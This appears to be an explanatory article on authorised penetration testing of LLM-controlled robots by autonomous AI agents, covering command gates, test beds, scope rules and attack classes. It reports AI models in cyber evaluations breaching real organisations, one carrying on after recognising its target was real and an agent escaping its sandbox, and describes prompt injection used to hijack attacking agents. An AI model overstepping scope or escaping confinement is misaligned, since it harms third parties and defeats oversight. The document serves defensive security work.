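# Penetration testing of AI-driven robot systems by autonomous agents

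## What is being tested and who does the testing

Penetration testing of AI-driven robot systems means attacking them with the owner's permission, so that the owner can find and repair weaknesses before someone else exploits them. These robots take instructions in ordinary language. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text, turns those instructions into actions. The robots usually also share a network and rely on their manufacturer's cloud service. Increasingly, the attacker is an AI agent too, meaning an LLM that has access to tools such as a command line or a radio adapter and chooses each step based on the result of the previous one.

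### Penetration tests, scans, safety tests and benchmarks

*CHECK penetration testing*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines penetration testing as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security with the tools an adversary might use. It compares the test to a medical check-up that finds high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it.

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards institute NIST, divides penetration testing into four phases. In planning, the parties agree on rules and goals, and management approves the test in writing. In discovery, the testers collect information about the system and compare its software with lists of known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, they try to exploit what they have found. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases. The attack phase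 loops back to discovery because a successful attack often exposes machines that the testers could not reach before. According to NIST, most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one would alone. In a robot system, such a combination can lead from a phone app to a motor.

A vulnerability scanner compares a system with a stored list of known problems and flags possible matches, while a penetration tester exploits a weakness to confirm that it exists. NIST warns that scanners raise many false alarms and also miss many real problems. In *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the British government tells public services to do both kinds of testing often while they build. Exploiting a weakness can damage the system or put it out of action, and NIST holds that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. If the system is a robot, the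 test may also harm people or objects nearby.

Safety tests are easy to confuse with penetration tests because both may involve hostile-sounding requests. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier surveys of such robots treated safety mostly as accurate execution, avoiding collisions and coping with a changing environment, with little attention to deliberate attackers. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test of software that connects language models to robots and limits what the models can make the robots do. The researchers gave four early-2026 models ten provocative prompts, such as a request to ignore the safety rules, and repeated each prompt ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proposed at least one forbidden action in 9% of cases and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 43%, and the software blocked every forbidden action.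 These results are useful evidence of how heavily each model relies on the safety limits, but the experiment did not test an intruder sending commands from another machine on the network.

Benchmarks measure how well an agent performs, whereas a penetration test assesses the system under attack. A common benchmark for AI agents that attack computers is the capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), in which the organisers hide a secret in a deliberately vulnerable system and the agent scores by retrieving it. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that CTF-style exercises tend to overstate what agents can do against real systems. Pass-or-fail scores also do not show whether an agent reasoned its way to the answer or merely suited the benchmark. So when a high-scoring agent finds nothing in a particular robot, this does not show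 that the robot is secure. The agent, like every tester, had limited time, and NIST points out that real attackers take as long as they need.

### From an instruction to a movement

The target system is everything under test: the robots, the language model that directs them, the network, the apps, the update channel and any cloud service in scope. The language model, here called the robot planner, turns instructions and observations into robot actions, but a good deal of ordinary software sits between it and the motors. ROSClaw is a convenient real example because its paper describes that software in detail. It has four tiers: the user interfaces; OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs the language model as an agent; the ROSClaw plugin with its tools and safety checks; and the robot's own software.

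Suppose a user types "Move forward 1 m", one of the tasks Cardenas and colleagues gave the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. OpenClaw passes the sentence to the robot planner along with a list of the robot's sensors, interfaces and speed limits. A discovery program compiles this list from the running robot, so it is up to date. The planner returns a proposed tool call, such as a request to publish a certain forward speed.

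The proposal then reaches the command gate, non-AI code that sits between the robot planner and the motors and accepts or refuses each command. ROSClaw calls its gate a "validator" and defines it as a function, (d, r) = V(u; P, M). Here u is the proposed call, P the safety policy and M the robot's capabilities; d is the decision, ALLOW or BLOCK, and r the reason. For direct movement commands, the policy limits speed (‖v‖ ≤ v_max) and rotation rate (|ω| ≤ ω_max). On the TurtleBot3, these limits are 1.0 metre per second and 1.5 radians per second. If the gate blocks a call, it returns the reason to the planner, which can try another plan. If it allows the call, the command goes to the middleware, the software that carries messages between the robot's programs, and then to the motor controller, which drives the wheels. Wheel sensors, a laser scanner and a camera measure the result, and the planner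 uses their readings in its next turn.

Cardenas and colleagues measured an average of 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per turn, depending on the model. A robot moving at the speed limit would cover 1.3 to 2.3 metres in that time. Balance, obstacle avoidance and force control need reactions within a tenth of a second, so dedicated controllers handle them below the planner. A tester can therefore look for dangerous behaviour in at least two places, the planner's decisions and these controllers, which act on messages without interpreting the instruction behind them.

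If speed limits were the only safeguard, a planner could get around them by sending its command through another interface or changing the robot's settings. ROSClaw prevents this with an allowlist, a list of permitted interfaces outside which the gate blocks everything. On the TurtleBot3, the list covered the velocity command, navigation to a chosen point, and reading from sensors; the researchers disabled general service calls and blocked changes to parameters. The discovery program may show the planner an interface that the allowlist forbids, because the researchers deliberately kept information about interfaces separate from permission to use them.

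The gate enforces its speed limit only on direct movement commands that pass through ROSClaw. When the planner instead sends a destination to the navigation software, the gate restricts and logs the request but leaves the driving to the robot's other controllers. The basic gate also does not check whether the path is clear, although an optional guard blocks forward motion when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 35 centimetres. Checking the path matters because, as Huang and colleagues observe, the same command to move forward can be harmless in an open space and catastrophic beside a person. None of these checks apply to messages that reach the motors without passing through ROSClaw. Cardenas and colleagues say that their guarantees are not formal safety certificates.

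An emergency stop and an audit log are somewhat separate from this chain. The emergency stop halts the robot whatever the planner does, so it is independent of the language model. Its name in the paper is in the style of a middleware interface, so it may still depend on the network, and a tester would want to know whether it does. The software can add entries to the audit log but cannot rewrite old ones. Each entry holds the time, the observation, the proposed call, the gate's decision with its reason, and the outcome. The log also includes blocked attempts, which is how the researchers could count them.

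### Networks, updates and the names of weaknesses

Most of the research on language models and robots uses ROS, the Robot Operating System, which is middleware with a set of tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. The ROS project's *Basic Concepts* describes ROS 2, the current generation, as a publish/subscribe system for passing messages between processes. The programs are called nodes, and they exchange messages on topics. For example, a camera node publishes images on one topic, and any node that needs images subscribes to it. Nodes find one another automatically, which the ROS documentation calls discovery.

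Support for ROS 1, the older generation, has ended. Scott (2024), in *Upcoming ROS 1 End of Life*, gave 31 May 2025 as the end date for its last release. The announcement *ROS Noetic End-of-Life* reported that 80% of the community had already moved to ROS 2, so a tester may well meet both generations. ROS 2 sends its messages over the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a general standard for exchanging data between machines. The course page *A Gentle Introduction to ROS* notes that DDS has security plugins, and a tester needs to establish early on whether the robot's builder has switched them on.

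Consumer robots add further connections. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner, which between them used nearly everything a tester is likely to meet:

- Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) is a short-range radio link, typically between a robot and a phone app. NIST put the average range of Bluetooth at 9 metres in 2008, but the data sheet for the window cleaner's radio module gives up to about 70.
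- MQTT is a lightweight messaging protocol for connected devices. Each device sends its messages to a central server, the broker, which forwards them to whoever has subscribed. One broker can serve a manufacturer's whole product line, and through it the testers could reach 267 lawnmowers from the one in front of them.
- Firmware is the built-in software that runs a device's hardware. Manufacturers replace it by update, over the internet or over BLE. A digital signature on the update, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, lets the robot check where the new software came from.

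Security specialists use a few public schemes to describe weaknesses. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one vulnerability. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of types of mistake, such as accepting a recorded message when somebody plays it back. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues scored their 38 findings themselves with CVSS but chose not to apply for CVE numbers, because they think the CVE system does little to get vulnerabilities fixed. A robot with no CVE entries may therefore still have known weaknesses.

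### The testing agent and its degree of autonomy

Such a test involves two AIs. The robot planner is part of the target system, while the testing agent belongs to the tester and carries out the authorised attack. Both can come from the same manufacturer. Cardenas and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a robot planner, and *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, outperformed all earlier systems as an attacker. The record still has to keep the two roles separate, because a planner's refusal of a harmful instruction is a result about the target, whereas a testing agent that refuses an attack or carries it out badly leaves a gap in the test.

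Testing agents start with different amounts of knowledge about the robot. Huang and colleagues distinguish white-box access, with full knowledge of the model and the robot's interfaces, from black-box access, in which the attacker can only speak or type to the robot as a user would. With gray-box access, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which language model the robot uses but not how its motor controllers work. White-box tests are best at exposing the worst case, while black-box tests most closely resemble an attack by an ordinary outsider. In the consumer robot tests, the agent began with only the product name.

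Autonomy varies as well. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, an earlier paper under the same series title, adapted the levels used for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything, without tools | None in practice |
| 1 | Nothing | Makes every decision, with conventional tools | Metasploit, a toolkit of known attacks |
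| 2 | Suggests strategies and writes code | Carries out every action | PentestGPT |
| 3 | Runs complete attacks in well-defined situations | Handles unusual cases, checks findings, plans repairs | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4 | Plans, scans, attacks and suggests repairs | Supervises | CAI |
| 5 | Everything, under all conditions | Nothing | None |

At Level 2 the AI advises. From Level 3 upwards it acts, and the human's role is increasingly limited to approving actions and intervening. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI, so CAI's place near the top of the table is partly a self-assessment, though he also calls the system semi-autonomous in practice.

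Mayoral-Vilches mainly complains that vendors blur these distinctions. The company XBOW advertised a penetration tester that needed no human input, yet its own security staff reviewed the findings before they went to HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies. Mayoral-Vilches does not count a test as Level 5 if a person can veto the outcome at any point, even in a review afterwards. Under this strict standard, an owner who sensibly keeps the right to stop a test near moving machinery would never have a Level 5 test, however capable the agent, so the level partly measures how people have arranged the work.

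*APT-Agent* (2026) calls its system fully autonomous because it went from reconnaissance to the removal of data without human help. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (September 2026) places current systems at Levels 3 and 4 because a person still has to review the findings before anyone submits them. It lists what is missing for Level 5: reliable checks that a repair has worked, sound decisions about what lies within scope, guarantees against accidental damage, and acceptance of the results by regulators. The two claims are compatible, since an agent can finish an attack unaided and still lack all of these. For robots, the guarantees against accidental damage are the most pressing. In the consumer robot tests, human operators guided the agent and stepped in for safety when a test extended into a manufacturer's cloud.

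Penetration testing has moved quickly from human testers towards autonomous agents. In 2018 the Robot Security Framework gave human testers a standard way to examine a robot's physical, network, firmware and application layers. PentestGPT, released in 2023, could reason about an attack and keep track of it across phases, but He and colleagues note that a person had to enter the commands and report the results. Later agents ran the commands themselves, a change that *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes as a move from copilots to autonomous agents. He and colleagues counted two papers on such systems in 2023, 37 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. Work on robots came late in this sequence. Alias Robotics published assessments of humanoid robots in 2025. In March 2026, *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing*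 (Somma, Großpointner and colleagues) presented a group of cooperating agents for ROS systems, which solved a robotics CTF exercise in all five runs.

### A constructed example: three carts and an arm

In this invented example, a warehouse has three carts that carry boxes and one robotic arm that packs them. The four machines form a fleet, meaning several robots that share a controller, credentials, a network or a cloud service. These four share all of them, and one robot planner directs the whole fleet. The robots exchange messages over ROS 2 on the warehouse's wireless network. They send status reports to the manufacturer's cloud through an MQTT broker and get firmware updates from that cloud. Technicians connect to a cart with a phone app over BLE. Red buttons on the walls and on each machine cut power to the motors through their own wiring.

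The command gate runs on the shared controller, between the robot planner and the middleware, and accepts only commands that carry a signed mission token. A token is a short data record that lists its own serial number, the one robot and one task it covers, the area where the robot may move, and the time the permission expires. A separate program, the mission service, issues and signs the token after a supervisor approves the job. The robot planner can use a token but cannot make one, because it does not hold the signing key.

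Suppose the supervisor approves a job for Cart 2 to bring a box from shelf 14 to the packing table. The mission service issues a token valid for ten minutes. The robot planner divides the job into moves and attaches the token to each command. The gate checks the signature, the robot, the area, the expiry time and a speed limit of 1 metre per second for every command, then passes the command on or refuses it. As Cart 2 drives, its sensors send its position to the planner. When the box reaches the table, the arm needs its own token.

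A valid token proves that the supervisor approved the mission, but not that a particular move serves it. A planner that has read misleading text, perhaps on a box label, could send Cart 2 on a pointless or obstructive route inside the permitted area with a valid token. The gate also checks only the commands that reach it, so if a cart's motor controller accepts messages from any program on the wireless network, an intruder there can command the cart without a token.

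## Setting the scope and building a safe test bed

A penetration test should find weaknesses like the unprotected motor controller in the warehouse. To confirm this one, the testing agent has to send a cart an unauthorized command, and the cart may hit a shelf or a person. Before the agent sends anything, the owner and the tester need to agree on what it may attack and build a test bed where it can do so safely.

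### Rules of engagement

The written agreement, which security testers call the rules of engagement, starts with permission from everyone entitled to give it. The warehouse company can permit attacks on carts it owns, but if it leases them, the leasing firm must also agree. Only the manufacturer can permit attacks on its cloud, because other customers depend on it too. If the manufacturer refuses, the tester can replace the cloud with a stand-in server and attack only the robot's end of the connection. The cloud itself then counts as untested.

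The agreement also lists every interface in scope. In the warehouse, these could be the ROS 2 network, the carts' Bluetooth link, the update channel, and the text and camera images that reach the robot planner. Anything else is out of scope, even if the agent finds a way in.

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed tests that had crossed such boundaries. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to three real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. Meta then said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traced the incidents at both developers to configuration errors. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in a test in May, according to a news report that Willison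 (2026) quotes.

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope. In one case the invented target company shared its name with a real website, which is a good reason to identify robots and servers by serial number and network address. Anthropic also says that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have exposed the problem sooner. This check is harder with robots, because a cart may have its own cellular modem for remote support that bypasses the test network's firewall, and a technician's phone can connect the cart to the cloud over Bluetooth.

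For physical motion, the agreement sets an area, a speed, a maximum load and a rule about who may be nearby. These limits must not depend on the command gate, because many attacks aim to get around it. Raised wheels, a fence and a wired stop button still work when the gate fails. If a person has to stop a cart by hand, the clearance it needs is roughly

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the cart's speed, t the time the person takes to react and a the braking deceleration. With t = 1 second and a = 1 m/s², a cart at the gate's limit of 1 metre per second needs 1.5 metres. If the motors can reach 2 metres per second, it needs 4 metres, and the tester should plan for 4.

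Somebody standing beside the robot needs the authority to stop the test without asking anyone. Halting the testing agent may not stop the robot, since a cart may carry on with the last command it received. Cutting the power can also be dangerous, because an arm without brakes can drop its load and a powered exoskeleton may have a person inside. The parties therefore agree on a safe state for each machine and on how to reach it. They also need a contact at the manufacturer if its cloud is in scope.

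Robots collect a lot of data unrelated to the test, such as images of workers and maps of the building. If the testing agent runs on a language model in a provider's cloud, the provider also receives everything the agent reads. The owner can avoid most of this exposure by planting fake records in the target system. An agent that retrieves one has proved that it could read the real records, so it can stop there.

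### Four kinds of test bed

A test bed is the copy of the target system that the agent attacks. The right copy depends largely on the attack class, a group of attacks that break the same security property, such as the rule that a robot obeys only authorised commands. The main options are simulation, containers, hardware in the loop and live robots. A container packages software to run in isolation, but it shares its host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. With hardware in the loop, the robot's real control board runs its real firmware, while a simulator supplies the sensor readings and responds to the motor commands.

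| Test bed | What it can reveal | What it hides | Where it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Dangerous plans, collisions between robots, results over thousands of runs | Friction, sensor faults, radio behaviour, often timing | Misleading text or images for the robot planner; attacks that spread through a fleet |
| Containers | Missing authentication, weak passwords, software crashes | Motors, radios, faults in particular chips, real delays | Forged or replayed messages; attacks on apps and servers |
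| Hardware in the loop | Firmware faults, how the board handles a bad update, reaction times | Momentum, wear, radio range in the building | Updates, motor controllers, stop circuits |
| Live robot | Radio range, stopping distance, the combined effect of all parts | Rare events, because runs are few, and attacks too dangerous to try | Bluetooth attacks; final confirmation of a finding |

Simulation can distort timing. Some simulators can pause their clock while the robot's planner works, so a cart that would have driven another metre or two stands still. Containers on a single computer also distort timing, because messages between them arrive almost instantly and rarely get lost. An attack that depends on the attacker's message arriving before the genuine one may succeed between containers but fail over a busy wireless network, or the other way round.

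Radio range has to be measured with real radios, because neither a container nor a simulation with an assumed range can establish it. In the warehouse, the range of the carts' Bluetooth link could determine whether an attacker has to enter the building or can sit in the car park.

It is sensible to try attacks on the cheaper, safer copies first and move only the promising ones onto real equipment. Somma and colleagues ran their ROS tests only in Docker containers. This is a reasonable choice for network attacks, but it does not show what a successful attack would do to a moving robot. A failed attack in simulation does not prove that the real robot is safe, because the simulator may lack the vulnerable component. A successful one may also overstate the danger if the real robot has a mechanical brake that nobody modelled.

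### Automation-Exploit: trying the attack on a replica first

In a memory-corruption attack, the attacker sends data that overwrites part of a program's working memory. The right data gives the attacker control of the program, but slightly wrong data usually crashes it. Andreucci and Castiglione (2026) note in *Automation-Exploit* that commercial platforms such as Pentera and NodeZero avoid these attacks because of this risk and prove access with harmless requests, while many AI agents try them directly on the target. Their system, published in April 2026, tries them first on a replica, which they call a digital twin.

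The system begins by trying to obtain a copy of the vulnerable program from the target. If it succeeds, it runs the copy in a container with matching system libraries. It then sends the same set of probes P, such as malformed web requests, to the target and the replica and compares their responses R:

R_target(p) ≡ R_twin(p) ± Δt for every probe p in P.

The responses include error codes and whether the connection stays open. Δt allows for network delay. If the replica passes, the agent attacks it. After a crash, the system records the contents of the processor's registers, starts a fresh replica and gives the record to the agent, which revises the attack. The agent tries the attack on the actual target only after it works on the replica, and then only once.

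Andreucci and Castiglione tested the system in eight scenarios, three of them with memory-corruption weaknesses. Two of the three used vulnerable programs that the researchers had written themselves, so the language models could not have memorised a solution. In these two, the replica crashed 14 times over five runs. The third used a public practice machine, and its replica never crashed. Building the replicas took 2.9% of the total time across the scenarios, while reconnaissance and copying files from the targets took 77.2%.

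The 14 crashes are good evidence that an agent should not develop this kind of attack on a live robot. The agent also can't be sure that it has crashed a real target, because a server that stops responding may instead be behind a firewall that has blocked the connection. A robot's behavior has even more possible explanations, since a cart that stands still may have crashed, refused the command, triggered its emergency stop or run out of battery.

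It is less clear how far the method carries over to robots. All the targets were virtual machines on an isolated network, and the system attacked one at a time. The comparison covers only the chosen probes, and two programs can give the same answers while arranging their memory differently. The replica is also unsuitable for attacks on the kernel, because containers share the host's kernel. Andreucci and Castiglione plan to emulate whole machines instead. An owner who commissions a robot test can supply the firmware, so the agent need not extract it. But the replica would have to match the robot's movements as well as its replies. A Δt of 0.2 seconds hardly matters for a web server, whereas a cart moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 centimetres in that time.

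Automation-Exploit also uses a second language model to review every claimed success. In one scenario with few attempts, half the attempts ended in a false claim. The reviewer rejected every false claim in the eight scenarios, but Andreucci and Castiglione acknowledge that two models can misread the same log in the same way. For a robot, the tester can reduce this risk with a success check, in which ordinary code automatically tests a condition using data from the target system, such as readings from a cart's wheel sensors.

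### Confining the testing agent

Clear instructions help, but the Anthropic incidents suggest that a tester should not rely on the agent's judgement. One of the three models stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. Another recognised that its target was real but carried on. The third correctly suspected that its target was real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. Still, the limits should be built into hardware and software that the agent cannot change.

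A firewall should limit the agent to an allowlist of network addresses and run on a separate machine for which the agent has no password. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, ran their attacking agents in virtual machines without internet access except for essential secure channels. Such an exception is hard to avoid if the agent's language model runs in the cloud. A firewall does not block Bluetooth, which reaches any device in range, including a neighbour's robots. For radio tests, the tester can use a shielded room or route the radio adapter's traffic through a small program that accepts only the listed devices.

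The agent may attack its confinement. According to Reuters, an OpenAI agent reached the internet during a cybersecurity test by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. A tester therefore has to keep the firewall and the agent's host up to date, and treat repeated attempts to reach a blocked address as a reason to stop the test.

Limiting the agent's tools is more of a compromise. A general command line lets the agent improvise, which is much of the agent's value, but makes its actions hard to check in advance. A narrower tool might check the recipient, message type and speed, then send one message to one cart. An agent limited to that tool will miss any weakness that needs a different one, and testers should note this in the test record.

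On a live robot, a person should approve every action that could cause movement. The approver should see the exact command, the robot and the expected motion, and each approval should cover only that command. Even restarting a controller or changing a parameter can move a robot, so it is safer to hold every action that changes the robot's state until the tester has tried it on another test bed. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) cites research in which a chain of individually harmless tool calls had a harmful result. An approver who sees one command at a time could allow such a chain, for instance by letting the agent switch off an obstacle sensor and, ten minutes later, drive the robot forward.

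A program outside the agent should log each command, reply and approval, along with the robot's sensor readings, using the same clock for all of them. Someone also has to read the log during the test. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but the company found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

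Between runs, the tester restores the test bed to a known state. Restoring a container takes seconds. On a physical robot, the tester has to restore the original firmware, passwords, maps and settings, and the battery charge and motor temperature will still differ. The tester also clears the robot planner's conversation history and the testing agent's notes, because a later success might otherwise depend on something left over from an earlier run.

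### When the target attacks the tester

A testing agent has to read what the target system sends back, and whoever controls the target controls that text. This exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection, which *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains. A language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions inside a web page, a document or a tool's response, so planted text can change which tool an agent chooses, the values it passes to the tool, or how it interprets earlier results.

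Pasquini and colleagues turned this weakness into a defence called Mantis, which adds decoy services with obvious flaws to a computer. When an agent exploits one, Mantis hides instructions in the decoy's reply so that a human operator would not see them on the screen. In one version, the instructions lead the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's machine. In another, they send it into an endless tree of invented folders, and none of the agents that entered turned back.

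Pasquini and colleagues report over 95% effectiveness in tests of three agents on three very easy practice machines, mostly using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ten runs of each set-up. These models are now two years old, so the percentage is probably a poor guide to current agents, but current agents still have to read their target's replies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The attackers controlled part of one data source, such as an email or a file, and tried to cause a harmful action. The organisers deliberately made this action closely related to the agent's task, which is the hard case for a testing agent because attacking computers is already its task.

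An authorised command and an unauthorised one can be almost identical, which T Y and Nath call the policy proximity problem. For example, a legitimate scan of Cart 2 would be illegal if run against the company next door. A filter that looks for hostile language will struggle to tell the two apart, while a firewall can simply check the address against its list. But the firewall cannot help if the planted text makes the agent misuse a permitted robot or report that it found nothing.

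A target system can contain hostile text even when its owner has commissioned the test. The security team may have installed decoys and forgotten to mention them, or a real intruder may have planted text before the test began. The agent can also plant the text itself. For example, if it puts a misleading label on a box to test the robot planner, the planner may copy the words into its log, where the agent later reads its own instructions as part of the target's output. Device names, status messages and the planner's replies can also carry instructions. The tester can have ordinary code reduce these messages to fixed fields, such as a number or an error code, before the agent sees them. This removes most of the planted text but also some of the clues a good tester would follow.

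T Y and Nath's survey, published in September 2026, covers threats to the testing agent more generally. It groups them into six categories and maps existing protections, or guardrails, to each.

| Threat category | What the attacker manipulates | Gap in current guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The data from which the model first learns | Testers depend on the model provider's protections and cannot verify them |
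| Fine-tuning and alignment | Later training that shapes the model's behaviour | The same dependence on the provider |
| Inference-time | Text the agent reads while it works | Safety filters conflict with legitimate attack work, and hostile text builds up and distorts later plans |
| Memory and knowledge | The agent's stored notes and reference documents | Agents do not check where stored information came from |
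| Multi-agent coordination | Messages between cooperating agents | Agents do not verify one another's roles, so one compromised agent can mislead the rest |
| Tools and execution | Tool descriptions, plugins, results and sequences of commands | Ambiguous commands can run before anything checks whether they are authorised |

Attacks in the first two categories require access to the model's development. T Y and Nath consider the most realistic attacker to be one who influences what the agent reads while it works, because the target itself is an untrusted source. Of the 20 testing systems they rated, 15 have high exposure to inference-time attacks and 13 to attacks on tools and execution. CAI, from Alias Robotics, is one of two systems with high exposure in all six categories, partly because it works with many models and external tools. The ratings are based on the systems' published designs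 and do not measure how often an attack would succeed.

The table shows gaps in the agent systems' internal protections. A tester can compensate for some of them from outside with the firewall, approvals and resets described above, but a reset does not fix a model that was compromised in training, and a firewall cannot detect whether one cooperating agent is misleading another. T Y and Nath call for guardrails that cover the model, memory, communication and tools together, and for standard tests of whether they work. Their survey does not address physical attacks, so a robot tester also has to consider what a compromised agent could do with the movements it is allowed to make.

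## Attack classes in the robot's software, network and updates

Once the scope is agreed and the test bed is running, the tester has to divide up the work. It is better to do this by attack class than by tool, because each class covers every way of breaking a single security property. A tool might be a Bluetooth scanner or a program that records network traffic.

Two attacks on robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, look similar but need different fixes. Researchers disclosed UniPwn in September 2025 and UniBLEed in August 2026. Both can start over Bluetooth and exploit the robot's Wi-Fi set-up, so a tester who classifies attacks by tool would group them together. But UniPwn used a secret key that was the same on every robot, while UniBLEed got an individual robot's key from Unitree's cloud. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*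 (2026) explains that the cloud did not check who owned the robot. Giving each robot its own key would have kept strangers out in the UniPwn case, but would not have stopped UniBLEed.

A property also gives the tester something to measure. For example, a wheel sensor can show whether Cart 2 moved on a stranger's command, whereas a category like "Bluetooth" can't be marked as passed or failed. The testing agent may choose different tools each time it runs, so the owner can compare two runs only if the categories do not depend on the tools.

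### Two schemes based on layers

The Robot Security Framework's physical, network, firmware and application layers are a useful list of places to test. However, the list has no separate layer for the manufacturer's cloud or the robot's planner, and it does not define what counts as a successful attack.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, give a more detailed scheme for humanoid robots. They searched four databases, found 530 papers and kept 89. From these they identified 39 attacks and 35 defences, which they sort into seven layers: physical parts, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, applications and the social interface, where people interact with the robot. They then score each robot using a table of attacks against defences, weighted by risk. The three robots they rated, Pepper, Digit and Unitree's G1 EDU, scored between 39.9% and 79.5%.

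These scores rate a robot's defences against attacks from the literature, not the share of attacks it withstood, so even the robot that scored 79.5% could be compromised through a single weakness not on the list. Surve and colleagues also found few studies of attacks that span more than one layer, which limits what their scheme can show about such attacks.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025) objects in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* that the field has too little evidence to systematise. He argues that most of the 89 studies examine isolated weaknesses and that testers discover the important flaws by taking real robots apart. The UniBLEed attack on the G1 supports his view. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the robot and found a route through its Bluetooth link, phone app, firmware and Unitree's cloud. A tester working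 from a general list could easily miss one of the flaws, which was in the file upload of the robot's chatbot. Still, the layers are a good reminder of which interfaces to include, and the tester can combine them with security properties in a table.

### The coverage matrix

A coverage matrix lists attack classes in rows and interfaces in columns. The matrix below is for the invented warehouse. The manufacturer has refused permission to attack its cloud, so the last column covers only the carts' link to a stand-in server.

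| Attack class | ROS 2 network | Bluetooth | Update channel | Link to the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authentication | Finding | No finding, 40 attempts | No finding, 15 attempts | |
| Shared or embedded credentials | No finding, 12 attempts | Finding | | |
| Unprotected or replayable messages | Finding | No finding, 30 attempts | No finding, 15 attempts | No finding, 25 attempts |
| Unsigned updates | Does not apply | Does not apply | No finding, 20 attempts | Does not apply |
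| Exposed data | Finding | No finding, 10 attempts | | No finding, 10 attempts |
| Loss of the stop function or of availability | Finding | | | No finding, 10 attempts |

An empty cell means that nobody tried, so the chance that an attempt would succeed could be anything from 0 to 100%. A cell with attempts but no finding provides some evidence, though often less than it seems to. For example, if the 40 failed attempts over Bluetooth were independent and each had the same chance p of success, the probability that all 40 would fail is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 7%, so the tester can be fairly confident that p is lower than that.

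Even the 7% applies only to attacks like the ones the agent tried. Sending the same forged message 40 times to software that always reacts the same way amounts to one attempt, so the tester should record how the attempts differed. The tester should also write in each empty cell why the test wasn't run, because an owner can act on a reason such as "no second radio available" but may take a blank to mean that no problem was found.

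In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and two independent researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, ran the testing agent CAI on a G1's own computer. The agent tried to log in anonymously to Unitree's message brokers, but the brokers rejected the attempt, so this login belongs in the matrix as an attempt without a finding. The agent also prepared logins with the robot's certificates, which the researchers held back for ethical reasons. The certificate login therefore belongs in the matrix as untested, although their paper treats the preparation as evidence that an attack is feasible.

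### Missing authentication

Designers often leave a robot's interface unprotected because they assume that only trusted programs can reach it. VulnCheck's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* describes such a flaw in the Go2, Unitree's robot dog, whose middleware did not check who had sent a message. An attacker on the same network could send the robot a small program, which it saved and assigned to a button on its handheld controller. When somebody pressed the button, the program ran as root, with full control of the robot's computer. The assignment survived a restart.

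The first of the two UniBLEed attacks, CVE-2026-76639, combined a similar gap with two other mistakes. The entry *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a bridge that passed outside messages to the robot's internal network without authentication, a key in a file that any program on the robot could read, and an upload function that let the sender choose where the robot stored a file. Together, these flaws gave an attacker on the local network root access to a computer in the G1. That computer controls the robot's motors, camera and speaker, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

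Input-handling flaws belong in the same row of the matrix if they let an attacker's text run as a command. Universal Robots, which makes factory robot arms, had such a flaw in its PolyScope 5 software. According to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, a server on the robot passed incoming text to the operating system without removing characters that the system treats as instructions. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but an attacker could use it only if the owner had switched the server on and left it reachable.

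In the warehouse, the agent sends Cart 2 a short movement command without any credentials, and the success check reads the wheel sensors to see whether the cart moved. The check should first confirm that the cart moves on an authorised command, because a cart with a flat battery would otherwise appear secure. For flaws that give an attacker control of a computer, the check can look for a harmless file that only root could have created.

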